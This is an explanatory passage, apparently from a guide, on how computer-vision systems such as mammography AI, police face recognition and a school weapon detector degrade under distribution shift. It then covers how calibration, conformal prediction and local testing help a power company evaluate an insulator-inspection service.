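Google's mammography system did well on stored images and then needed adjusting when it reached live ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) first tested it on 115,973 mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. In those services a radiologist, called the first reader, examines each mammogram before a second one does. The comparison with the first reader was:

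| | First reader | Google's system |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 43.7% | 54.1% |
| Specificity | 95.2% | 94.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.54 | 9.33 |

Both sensitivities look low because the study also counted cancers that appeared during 39 months of follow-up. Dividing 7.54 by 0.437 gives about 17 cancers per 1,000 women, more than twice as many as the first reader found. Some of the 17 were probably invisible at screening.

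The researchers then ran a silent trial, in which the system processed 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without influencing anyone's care. The live images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. The trial caught the problem before it could affect a patient, which is the main argument for running one.

Recalibration can undo a uniform change in scores, as it can after a provider's update. However, if the new images also make cancers harder to tell from healthy tissue, recalibration can restore the old number of alarms but not the old sensitivity. The researchers could see within weeks if the system was flagging too many women, but counting the cancers it missed takes years, because many are found only at the next screening or when a woman notices a lump.

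De Vries and colleagues reported a related problem in 2023, when a commercial mammogram reader's recall rate changed after a software update on the X-ray machines. Recall rate here means the share of women called back for further tests, not sensitivity. New machine software changes the pixels but not whether a woman has cancer, so this is a clear example of covariate shift. It is also easy to miss, because the people who maintain the X-ray machines may not know that another program depends on how the images look.

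Chest X-ray networks showed the same problem early on. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia often did worse at hospitals that had not supplied their training images. Such networks could also recognise the hospital an image came from. This worries radiologists because a network could use the hospital as a shortcut instead of looking for signs of disease.

In the largest study of mammography AI in routine use, radiologists found cancer at a higher rate with AI support and did not call women back more often. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023, of whom 260,739 had their mammograms read with AI support. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. They called back 37.4 women per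 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it.

These results measure radiologists and software together. If the software had become worse at one site, the radiologists there might have compensated, leaving the combined figures almost unchanged. The radiologists also chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed, although that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gain in detection. The results are good evidence that pairing radiologists with this AI works, but a hospital that wants to remove a radiologist would need to know the software's own error rate.

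A result for one version of a product may not apply to the next. Makers of approved mammography models update them regularly, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026). Brant and colleagues warn that an update meant to improve a medical system may make it worse. Customers of a general service face the same risk.

### Face recognition in the Police National Database

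British police search about 19 million custody photographs to identify a face from a security camera, phone or doorbell. They make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software, from the German company Cognitec, compares the new image with each stored photograph and returns the most similar faces that score above a threshold.

The Home Office commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, and published the results in December 2025 (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The 401 volunteers, from acting agencies and the police cadets, posed for custody-style pictures, snapshots and selfies. The laboratory put one picture of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody photographs and searched for the volunteers using their other pictures. It also ran searches after removing the volunteer's picture,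 so that any match had to be false.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The trouble came from searches for people who were not in the database:

| Threshold | Right person returned | False match, all volunteers | False match, white women | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
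| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

A false match can lead the police to treat someone in the database as a possible suspect. That person is usually of the same ethnic group and sex as the unknown person in the search photograph, who is not directly harmed by the error.

Press reports said that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. That ratio comes from the 0.80 row and is very imprecise because it is based on only about one false match for white women (0.1% of their searches, assuming the 82 white women who volunteered each contributed an average number). The ratio also depends heavily on the threshold, falling to about 12 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.70, even though the gap in percentage points grows. The difference itself is clear, since about 58 searches for Black women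 produced a false match at 0.80.

The volunteers' photographs were sharp and mostly well posed, so these differences came from a weakness in the model, not from poor security-camera footage. The software also missed correct matches more often for some groups than for others. At a threshold of 0.90, it returned the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

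#### From the test to real searches

The test measured the algorithm that police use but not its error rate in their hands. The real database has about 106 times as many photographs, so each search has far more chances to find a lookalike. If every comparison had the same small, independent probability p of a false match, a search of N photographs would produce at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

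On that assumption, a false-match rate of 0.2% in the test would become about 19% in the full database, and 2.7% would become about 94%. The true increase is probably smaller, because a few faces resemble many others and account for a large share of the false matches. Blurred photographs change the scores of both true and false matches, and the National Physical Laboratory says the threshold may need adjusting for them.

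The mix of people in the searches also affects the results. The laboratory's database had equal numbers of men and women from each of three ethnic groups, and its main results come from a fairly balanced set of volunteers. The laboratory then recalculated the results as if the searches followed the ethnic and gender mix of people arrested in England and Wales, most of whom are white men. As with the day and night photographs, only the mix changed, and at a threshold of 0.70 the share of searches with a false match fell from 34% to 13%.

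The false matches were still unevenly distributed. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests but 9% of the top-ranked false matches, while white men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false matches. An overall error rate of 13% would not have shown this disparity, so a police force has to count errors separately for each group to detect it.

### A threshold that police raised and lowered

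*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, 2025) reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, responded by raising the threshold. According to internal documents, the change greatly reduced the bias. It also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a useful tactic had stopped working, and the council reversed the increase. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026) dates the reversal to November 2024, the same month chief constables were told of the increase.

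None of this was distribution shift. The model and the searches were the same before and after, and only the threshold moved.

Whether the higher threshold was a mistake depends on how many of the lost matches were correct. After the change, 420 of every 1,000 searches no longer gave officers a possible suspect. On the volunteers' photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false match and lowered the true match rate by only 7 percentage points. If real searches behaved the same way, most of the matches the forces lost were false. But a blurred face tends to score lower even against the right person, so the forces may well have lost many more true matches than the test suggests. To find out, they could have repeated old searches at both thresholds, using cases in which other evidence had established who the person was.

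The Home Office and the police chiefs declined to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use, but the Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the software returned a match in over 99% of the test searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's table, a rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are clear.

The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had not been told. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). There had been earlier signs of the problem. Wilding and Boffey report that the police moved to a newer Cognitec algorithm in 2021, and that Home Office tests the following year found seven times as many correct matches but more false matches for women than for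 men.

The police could keep the version they had chosen, and they kept it for years. This spared them the unrequested model changes that customers of general services often worry about, but it left them to decide when to upgrade. The laboratory tested version 5.5, but Cognitec was already selling 5.9. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the company as saying that upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias, though this is the vendor's own account.

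The Home Office has chosen to change supplier and has bought an algorithm from the French company Idemia. The laboratory also tested this algorithm, and the Home Office says it can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. The Home Office planned to begin operational trials in early 2026. The police inspectorate has since recommended that the new national system be in place by December 2027.

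### What officers did with the matches

The Home Office defended the old algorithm mainly on the grounds that people check its results. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then looks for other evidence before acting. This safeguard is sensible but harder to apply than it sounds, because the software selects the faces most similar to the suspect's from a database of millions, so a reviewer will often find the false candidates convincing.

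The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined the safeguard in 2026. Its report, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, says that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but according to Biometric Update, about a third of officers thought it did or were unsure. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. Respondents made up only 13% of eligible users, so the figure for all eligible users could be quite different.

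LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectorate as finding a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action". These are human errors, although a false match may have prompted them. A better algorithm would produce fewer false matches, but officers could still accept the remaining ones without question.

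The inspectorate could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Police forces had reported none by November 2025, but their records are weak evidence that there were none. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their face searches. According to police chiefs' figures reported by LBC, two forces audited the correct number and ten audited more than required. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 sent in incomplete returns or none. In a letter to the government, a UK parliamentary committee referred to allegations that face recognition had led to wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities, including one after the laboratory's report.

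The data regulator also audited five police forces. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* (2026) describes interviews, demonstrations of the technology, and reviews of policies and records. The regulator made 107 recommendations, but this kind of audit can show that a force follows its procedures without measuring how often its matches are wrong.

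### Live face recognition in Essex

Police also use face recognition on live video, usually from a van that scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. Essex Police uses software from Corsight AI, a rare example of a product that has been tested both in the laboratory and in the field.

The National Physical Laboratory (2026) also ran this laboratory test, using recordings made for the Metropolitan Police in 2022. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* (2026) reports that, with a watchlist of 18,000 photographs, the software identified 89% of the people on the list and raised a false alarm for about one in 5,700 of the others. Differences between demographic groups were not statistically significant at thresholds of 55 and 63 on Corsight's own scale, according to Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live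 Facial Recognition Algorithm*.

University of Cambridge researchers recruited nearly 200 people to walk past the cameras during a real deployment. With the threshold at 55, the software identified just over half of those on the watchlist. The researchers also found that the software was significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other groups. Essex Police paused its use of the system while the force dealt with the findings.

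The fall from 89% to about half is too large to be chance. Even if only 100 of the volunteers were on the list, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. The obvious explanation would be changes in light, distance and head angle, which are all forms of covariate shift. The 89% may also have been measured at a different threshold, or on a newer version of the algorithm than the Cambridge researchers tested. Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* (2026) reports that the force believes it has corrected the bias by updating the algorithm. Running the same version at the same threshold on both sets of people would separate these causes.

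Essex resumed deployments in April 2026. Corsight has since announced 57 arrests and no false matches in scans of 353,000 faces. At the rate measured in the laboratory, that many scans would have produced about 60 false alarms. The update, a shorter watchlist or a higher threshold could explain the difference. Faces in the street may also score lower than faces in the recordings, which would reduce false alarms but also cause the system to miss more people on the watchlist. The company's figures leave out these misses, so they do not show whether the system has become more accurate or only flags fewer people.

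The same gap affects the best-known figures from London. POST, the research office that advises Parliament on science, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct. That precision of 99.5%, far above the 27% that the power company could expect with its cracked insulators, is strong evidence that officers can usually trust an alert. It does not measure sensitivity. To measure that, a force has to send people it has put on the list past the cameras, as the Cambridge researchers did.

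### The gun alarm in Baltimore County

In October 2025, police with drawn guns surrounded a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after a security system flagged him as possibly armed. He had been eating a bag of crisps after football practice. The system, made by Omnilert, looks for weapons in video from the school's cameras and sends each alert to a person for review.

Safety staff correctly cancelled the alert, but the police still came. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), Omnilert raised the alert at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23.

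The software caused the false alarm, but miscommunication between people led to the police response. Other staff receive notices of alerts and cancellations for information only, and the cancellation did not stop the call to the police. Either a more accurate detector or a rule that only the reviewers may call the police would have prevented this incident.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and found no bias in the system, but called for more training, according to The Banner, a local news outlet. The inspector general also concluded that the student's hand movement had triggered the alert. The first accounts had suggested it was the bag. GovTech reports that the district's superintendent had defended the system within days.

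We cannot tell whether these cameras suffered from distribution shift. An unusual camera angle could have caused the false alarm, but so could a detector that makes this mistake everywhere or a threshold set low to avoid missing a gun. One incident also doesn't give an error rate. Estimating one would require the number of alerts over a period, the share that reviewers cancelled and the results of tests with replica weapons. Guns are so rare in schools that even a very good detector would probably raise mostly false alarms, just as the power company's precision falls when cracks become rare. A district that buys such a system therefore has to plan for routine false alarms and ensure that the reviewers' decision reaches everyone who might call the police.

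## What a confidence score means in a new domain

When British police chiefs raised the threshold for face matches, they chose a point on a scale that the software's maker had defined. The power company does the same when it acts on every "cracked" label that scores 80 or more. The true chance that a label with a score of 80 is correct may be quite different from 80%, especially on images unlike those the provider used.

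### From image to score

For each possible label, a classifier computes a number called a logit, which is higher the better the image fits the label. Most classifiers that choose one label from a list then convert the logits into scores with the softmax function:

score of label k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit of label k. If "cracked" has a logit of 3 and "intact" has a logit of 0, the scores are 95% and 5%. The formula makes the scores add up to 100%, but it doesn't guarantee that 95% of the labels with a score of 95% are correct. Rekognition must calculate its scores differently, because the scores for its lighthouse picture add up to far more than 100%.

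Training can also push scores too high. A network that classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this effect in a network trained on small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, while a measure that penalises confident mistakes got worse.

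The scale of the scores is partly arbitrary too. Suppose a model like CLIP gives a photograph a similarity of 0.30 to "cracked insulator" and 0.25 to "intact insulator". The developer divides these similarities by a constant called the temperature before applying the softmax. With the same model and photograph, "cracked" scores 51% at a temperature of 1 and 99% at a temperature of 0.01.

Scores from two models are therefore not comparable. *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports these averages for two medical models on the same two sets of chest X-rays:

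| X-rays | Model | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID | BioMedCLIP | 84% | 95% |
| COVID | MedCLIP | 79% | 50% |
| RSNA18 | BioMedCLIP | 50% | 79% |
| RSNA18 | MedCLIP | 48% | 34% |

A customer who switched from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP and kept a threshold of 80 would probably lose most of its labels, even though the two models are almost equally accurate. The same BioMedCLIP score also means different things on the two sets. Two versions of the same service can differ in this way too, because an update can shift every score.

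### Calibration and its error

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every score p, the share of labels with that score that are correct is p:

P(label is correct | score = p) = p

The usual measure of the departure from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the labels into bins by score, takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of labels in its bin:

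ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

Suppose the power company checks 500 labels. One group of 400 has an average score of 0.95, and 300 of those labels are correct. The other 100 have an average score of 0.55, and 50 are correct. The accuracies are 0.75 and 0.50, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17. Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10 on ordinary test images.

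A low ECE does not make a model useful. A service that gave every photograph a 2% chance of showing a crack would be perfectly calibrated in an ordinary month but would not help anyone find one. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Because 98% of the insulators are intact, easy photographs can keep ECE low even when the few scores near the threshold have large errors, so the company should check those scores separately.

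### Recalibrating with local photographs

Recalibration replaces each score with a better estimate of the chance that the label is correct. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number, T, which the customer chooses to fit a set of labelled images. A T above 1 makes the scores less extreme.

Customers of a vision service do not see the logits, but they can often manage without them. If the service returns softmax scores for all the labels, the logarithms of those scores can stand in for the logits. If it returns only one score p for "cracked", the company can fit a curve to it, a method known as Platt scaling:

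recalibrated score = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The company chooses a and b to make its engineers' labels as probable as possible. Setting a = 1/T and b = 0 gives temperature scaling for two labels. If the 500 labels above all had the average score of their bin, a temperature of 2.7 would turn 0.95 into 0.75 and 0.55 into 0.52, reducing the ECE from 0.17 to about 0.005. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising series of steps, is more flexible but needs more labelled images to be reliable. Whichever method it uses, the company should first lower the minimum score in its requests, or it will have no low scores to fit.

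Recalibration works very well on familiar images. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of one of Guo and colleagues' networks from 16.5% to 1.3%. But Platt scaling and temperature scaling don't change how the photographs rank, so an intact insulator that scored higher than a cracked one still does. Recalibration therefore makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't help the service distinguish cracks from shadows.

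#### After another shift

A calibration curve fitted to summer images can be wrong in winter. If fog reduces the accuracy of labels that score 0.95 from 75% to 40%, the curve will still convert that score to 0.75.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested temperature scaling on satellite and aerial images. They took 16 fixed image encoders, trained an output layer on each and chose a temperature using 400 clear images. When they added artificial cloud at the third of five levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling slightly raised the ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Pretraining on satellite or aerial images therefore gave no protection, though the two groups also differed in design and size. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025)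 found that recalibration helps under mild corruption but can make scores worse when the shift is severe.

Real shifts may be less extreme than artificial cloud. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models and tested them on changes such as new scanners, hospitals and locations. For single models, the most reliable remedy was to enlarge the calibration set by about a tenth with unrelated pictures of textures. This improved calibration after the shift but sometimes made it worse on familiar images. The researchers could see their models' full outputs, so the method may not work as well for a customer who receives one score per label. For the power company, labelling some January photographs and refitting the curve is safer.

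### Choosing a threshold from costs

With a calibrated probability p that an insulator is cracked, the company should flag the photograph if the expected cost of ignoring it is higher than the expected cost of a false alarm:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

This is the same as

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm wastes $20 of an inspector's time and a missed crack costs an average of $380, the company should flag every photograph with more than a 5% chance of showing a crack. Using a default threshold of 50% instead would be a costly mistake.

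The company can also choose a threshold without calibrating the scores, by adding up the costs at several thresholds on labelled photographs. Suppose it gets these results for 10,000 photographs:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost with 200 cracked | Cost with 50 cracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 95% | 88% | $27,320 | $24,830 |
| 80 | 90% | 95% | $17,400 | $11,850 |
| 85 | 70% | 98% | $26,720 | $9,680 |

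A threshold of 80 costs the least of the three in an ordinary month, but 85 costs less after crews have replaced the oldest insulators. This prevalence shift lowers the probability of a crack at a given score. Among photographs that score between 80 and 85, about 12% show a crack in the ordinary month and 3% in the later one, which is below the 5% needed to justify an inspection.

### Sending uncertain photographs to people

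The company does not have to accept every answer. It could send photographs that score 80 or more to an inspector, have an office engineer take a quick second look at those between 60 and 80, and leave the rest. Researchers call this abstention or selective prediction. It saves work only if the service makes more of its mistakes on the photographs it is least confident about.

Distribution shift can destroy the relationship between confidence and accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues withheld the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence and measured accuracy on the rest. This raised accuracy on clear images, but the gain shrank to nothing as the corruption became more severe. For the most overconfident models it became negative, meaning the withheld answers were correct more often than the rest. The power company can check for this by having an engineer review a random sample of the confident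 answers as well. If those are wrong as often as the uncertain ones, selecting photographs for review by low confidence finds no more mistakes than selecting them at random.

### Images outside the model's competence

A model that must divide 100% between "cracked" and "intact" can easily give 95% to one of them when the photograph shows a burnt polymer insulator. Unfamiliar images therefore don't reliably produce a low top score.

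Out-of-distribution detectors often use the features that a network computes before its final scores. One common method measures how far an image's features are from those of the nearest training image. The provider keeps both the features and the training images, but the power company can build a substitute with a downloadable model such as DINOv3:

1. It converts the photographs on which it validated the service into lists of numbers.
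2. It sets a distance limit that only 1% of other familiar photographs exceed.
3. It sends any new photograph beyond the limit to a person.

At that limit, the detector would unnecessarily send about 100 ordinary photographs a month to a person. It would probably catch thermal images, but not a hairline crack in an otherwise familiar photograph. It could also flag snowy photographs that the service handles correctly.

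Lehmann and colleagues recommend research on such detectors but did not test any. Their other measurements suggest that the choice of model matters. When they corrupted the images, the features of the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images changed less than those of the other encoders, but their accuracy fell just as much. A detector that relied on their features might miss the corruption.

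### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it in the 1990s. The version called split conformal prediction works with any pretrained model, as *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains, so the power company could use it as follows:

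1. Engineers label n random photographs from routine flights, say 499.
2. For each one, the company computes 1 minus the score of the correct label. A high result means that the service did badly.
3. It sorts the results and finds the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate it will accept. With α = 0.1, this is the 450th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new photograph, it keeps every label for which 1 minus the score is at most 0.70, meaning every label that scores at least 0.30.

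If "cracked" scores 0.95 and "intact" 0.05, only "cracked" remains. If they score 0.55 and 0.45, both remain, and the photograph goes to a person. The method guarantees that

P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The scores do not have to be calibrated. The guarantee requires only that the labelled photographs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new photograph's result is then equally likely to take any of the 500 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 450.

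The guarantee is an average over all photographs, so when cracks are rare, a system that always answered "intact" would meet a 90% target and miss every crack. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) reports an example from skin images. The sets contained the correct label in 96.4% of accepted cases overall, but in only 77.0% of cases of actinic keratosis, a kind of sun damage. The power company can avoid this by running steps 2 and 3 on cracked insulators alone. At least 90% of cracks will then have "cracked" in their set, even if cracks become rarer, as long as they look the same.

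#### What weighting can restore

Covariate shift breaks exchangeability. If the labelled photographs are mostly clear and the new ones mostly foggy, the limit in step 3 will be too low and the sets will leave out the correct label too often. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee held on Camelyon17's familiar tissue images but failed after a domain shift, and also when only the mix of labels changed.

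Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, 2019) showed how to restore the guarantee by giving each labelled example its importance weight w(x), as in reweighting a test result. They tested this on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% with one, and weighting raised the shifted result to 90.8%. The researchers had created the shift themselves, so they knew the exact weights. A customer has to estimate them, so the guarantee is no longer exact.

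Weighting also reduces the amount of useful data. Tibshirani and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the effective number of examples:

effective n = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the earlier example, 2 of 1,000 labelled photographs showed snow. Each snowy photograph has a weight of 150 and each of the others about 0.7, so the effective number of photographs is only about 22. Weighting cannot make up for kinds of image missing from the labelled set or for a changed definition of a crack.

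### Confidence from multimodal models

When a multimodal model returns boxes without scores, the company can get scores by asking the model to state its confidence, or by sending the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. Either number needs its own test against the engineers' labels.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open multimodal models on questions about medical images. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the agreement between its answers was used as its confidence. Each model's average confidence was 19 to 34 percentage points higher than its accuracy. The largest Qwen3-VL tested was right 65% of the time, with an average confidence of 95%. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated, and neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor most other prompt changes reliably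 helped.

For medium-sized models, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with a fixed choice of answers, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open questions. Byun and colleagues fitted and tested the curves on questions from the same datasets, so these results do not show that a curve would still work at another hospital. They did not test commercial models, which may be better or worse calibrated.

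Stated confidence was also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across three of the medium-sized models, the probability that a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one ranged from 52% to 71%, where guessing gives 50%. Platt scaling cannot improve this probability because it preserves the order of the scores. Byun and colleagues raised the probability by an average of 5 percentage points by also checking whether the answers changed when they slightly altered the image. That takes 20 requests per image, or 200,000 a month for the power company.

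Fine-tuning can directly improve the confidence a model states. Carman (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, used it to reduce the calibration error of two open models by at least 60% on medical questions. A customer who cannot retrain the model can still fit a curve to correct its stated confidence, provided the model uses enough different values. If it writes "95" for almost every photograph, the curve can correct that number, but an inspector still cannot use it to decide which photographs to check first.

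## Testing a service before specialised use

Only a test on the power company's own photographs can show how many of its cracked insulators a service will find. Such a test takes weeks of engineers' time, so the company should first read existing results from providers and researchers, which may be enough to rule a service out.

### What providers publish

AWS publishes service cards for some of its functions, with intended uses, test results and advice. The card for Rekognition's face matching, current as of October 2024, reports tests by iBeta, an accredited laboratory, on sharp, well-lit identity photographs with nothing covering the face. At a threshold of 95, Rekognition matched two pictures of the same person at least 99.97% of the time in each of six groups defined by skin tone and gender. It wrongly matched pictures of two different people at most about once in 830,000 comparisons.

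AWS does not promise customers the same results, and warns that error rates will probably differ between a phone that takes sharp, frontal selfies and a doorway camera that takes darker, blurrier images. It tells customers to test the service on their own content, choose a threshold using representative labelled pairs and set rules for the images they accept. It also advises them to consider retesting periodically, because the images or the service may change. This is sound advice, but the power company would have no comparable figure to start from, because the face-matching card does not cover label detection. Neither does AWS's *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID*, a 2022 card for software that reads American identity documents.

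Google's *Object Detection* is more informative for someone with unusual photographs. It reports an mAP of 43 on about 40,000 images from a public collection and 34 on about 5,000 of Google's own images of consumer products. The two sets have different classes, so the gap does not measure distribution shift alone. Google also lists conditions that may reduce accuracy, including long distances, oblique angles, blur and harsh light, all of which are common in drone photography. An object must fill at least 1% of the image to be detected. In a 20-megapixel photograph, that is a square about 450 pixels wide, far larger than most cracks. But the card describes a design from the late 2010s, and Google may have replaced the model since.

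Microsoft's *Image Analysis transparency note* contains no accuracy figures, although Microsoft says it calculates precision, recall and F1 on several collections. The note defines average precision both as the share of identified classifications that were correct, which is ordinary precision, and as the area under the precision–recall curve. It also equates a confidence score with the accuracy of a prediction, which is true only if the scores are calibrated. Microsoft forbids using the service for medical diagnosis and does not currently recommend custom models for "business-critical environments", which might well include power lines.

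Documentation was less complete in 2019. Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2020), in *Requirements of API Documentation*, surveyed 104 developers and examined the documentation that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had online in March 2019. Ten kinds of information that developers valued were not fully available from all three providers. Only Amazon offered troubleshooting hints, and only for video. The researchers drew their documentation checklist from studies of ordinary software, so their results concern ease of programming more than evidence of accuracy.

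A specialised product doesn't necessarily come with better evidence. Researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States to registered prospective trials, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

### The limits of public benchmarks

*Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at a Chinese grid operator, is the closest published test to the power company's problem. It tested seven multimodal models on 2,021 cropped drone images of power line parts. The models could classify each part as normal or defective, or answer "cannot judge". Without further training, the four largest models missed between 40% and 64% of the defects, while the two smallest flagged most of the normal parts.

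The table applies three of the measured error rates to 10,000 images, 200 of which show a defect:

| Model | Defects flagged | Defects missed | Defects not judged | Sound parts flagged | Sound parts not judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B, zero-shot | 160 | 0 | 40 | 6,872 | 2,530 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, zero-shot | 111 | 80 | 10 | 203 | 468 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 190 | 10 | 0 | 63 | 0 |

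InternVL3.5-2B missed nothing, but people would still have to review about 9,600 of the 10,000 images. A test that measured only misses would make it look like the best of the three.

The fine-tuned model's results are impressive, but the company could not count on them. The benchmark covered rust, corrosion, missing caps, nests, peeling paint and torn parts, but not cracks, and each image was already cropped to the relevant part. Defects also appeared in 38% of the test images, and the defect rate can affect which model is cheaper. If a missed defect costs 19 times as much as a false alarm and manual review is free, InternVL3.5-2B is cheaper on the benchmark than the larger InternVL3.5-8B, which missed 63% of defects but raised very few false alarms. If only 2% of images show a defect, the smaller model is cheaper only when a miss costs more than about 54 times as much as a false alarm,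 so at 19 times the company should prefer the larger one.

Published scores for insulators often come from a single dataset. *Deep Learning in Automated Power Line Inspection* (2025) lists several detectors with an mAP above 90, but notes that one detector's results may not generalise because its developers tested it mainly on one dataset. These scores also often measure how well a model finds insulators, which is easier than judging their condition.

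A benchmark can also overstate accuracy if the provider trained on its images. Suppose a service labels 95% of its training images correctly and 70% of new ones. If it trained on 40% of the benchmark's images, it will score 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80% on the benchmark, but only 70% on comparable new images. In Roboflow's *Comparing Custom Models to Google Cloud Vision API*, Google's detector did better on COCO than Roboflow had expected, and Roboflow ran further tests to check whether Google had trained on it. Roboflow sells a rival product, but the suspicion is reasonable because COCO is public and developers often train on it.

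The company's own photographs avoid this problem as long as they stay private. AWS lets customers opt out of having their content used for training, and the company should do so before it sends any test photographs.

### Defining the task

The company should first write down which decision the service will influence. If the service only moves suspicious photographs to the top of an inspector's queue, a missed crack causes a delay. If nobody looks at the unflagged photographs, the crack could stay on the line until it causes a failure. The second use requires much higher sensitivity. The cost of each error also depends on the decision, so the earlier figures of $380 for a miss and $20 for a false alarm would apply to only one of these uses.

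The company then sets conditions that each photograph must meet, such as daylight, no fog and an insulator at least 400 pixels long. A person examines the photographs that fail, and the company includes them in the results. If a tenth of the photographs fail, people must examine 1,000 a month, however accurate the service is on the rest.

Next, the company maps the service's labels to its own categories. It might decide that "crack" and "fracture" both count as cracked, that "damage" counts only if the service also returns "insulator", and that a chipped rim is a separate category. It should settle these rules before seeing the test results, using a few dozen photographs that it excludes from the test. If a fixed-label service returns the same labels for cracked and intact insulators, the company can reject it immediately. For a multimodal model, the company decides in advance on the prompt,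 the permitted answers and how to count "cannot judge".

### Choosing and labelling the photographs

The test photographs should come from the flights on which the company will use the service, with the same drones, sites and file processing. An archive of known cracks is a poor substitute if most of its images are close-ups. Photographs taken only in June cannot show how well the service will work in January. The company can either collect test images for a year or approve the service for summer and test it again when there is snow.

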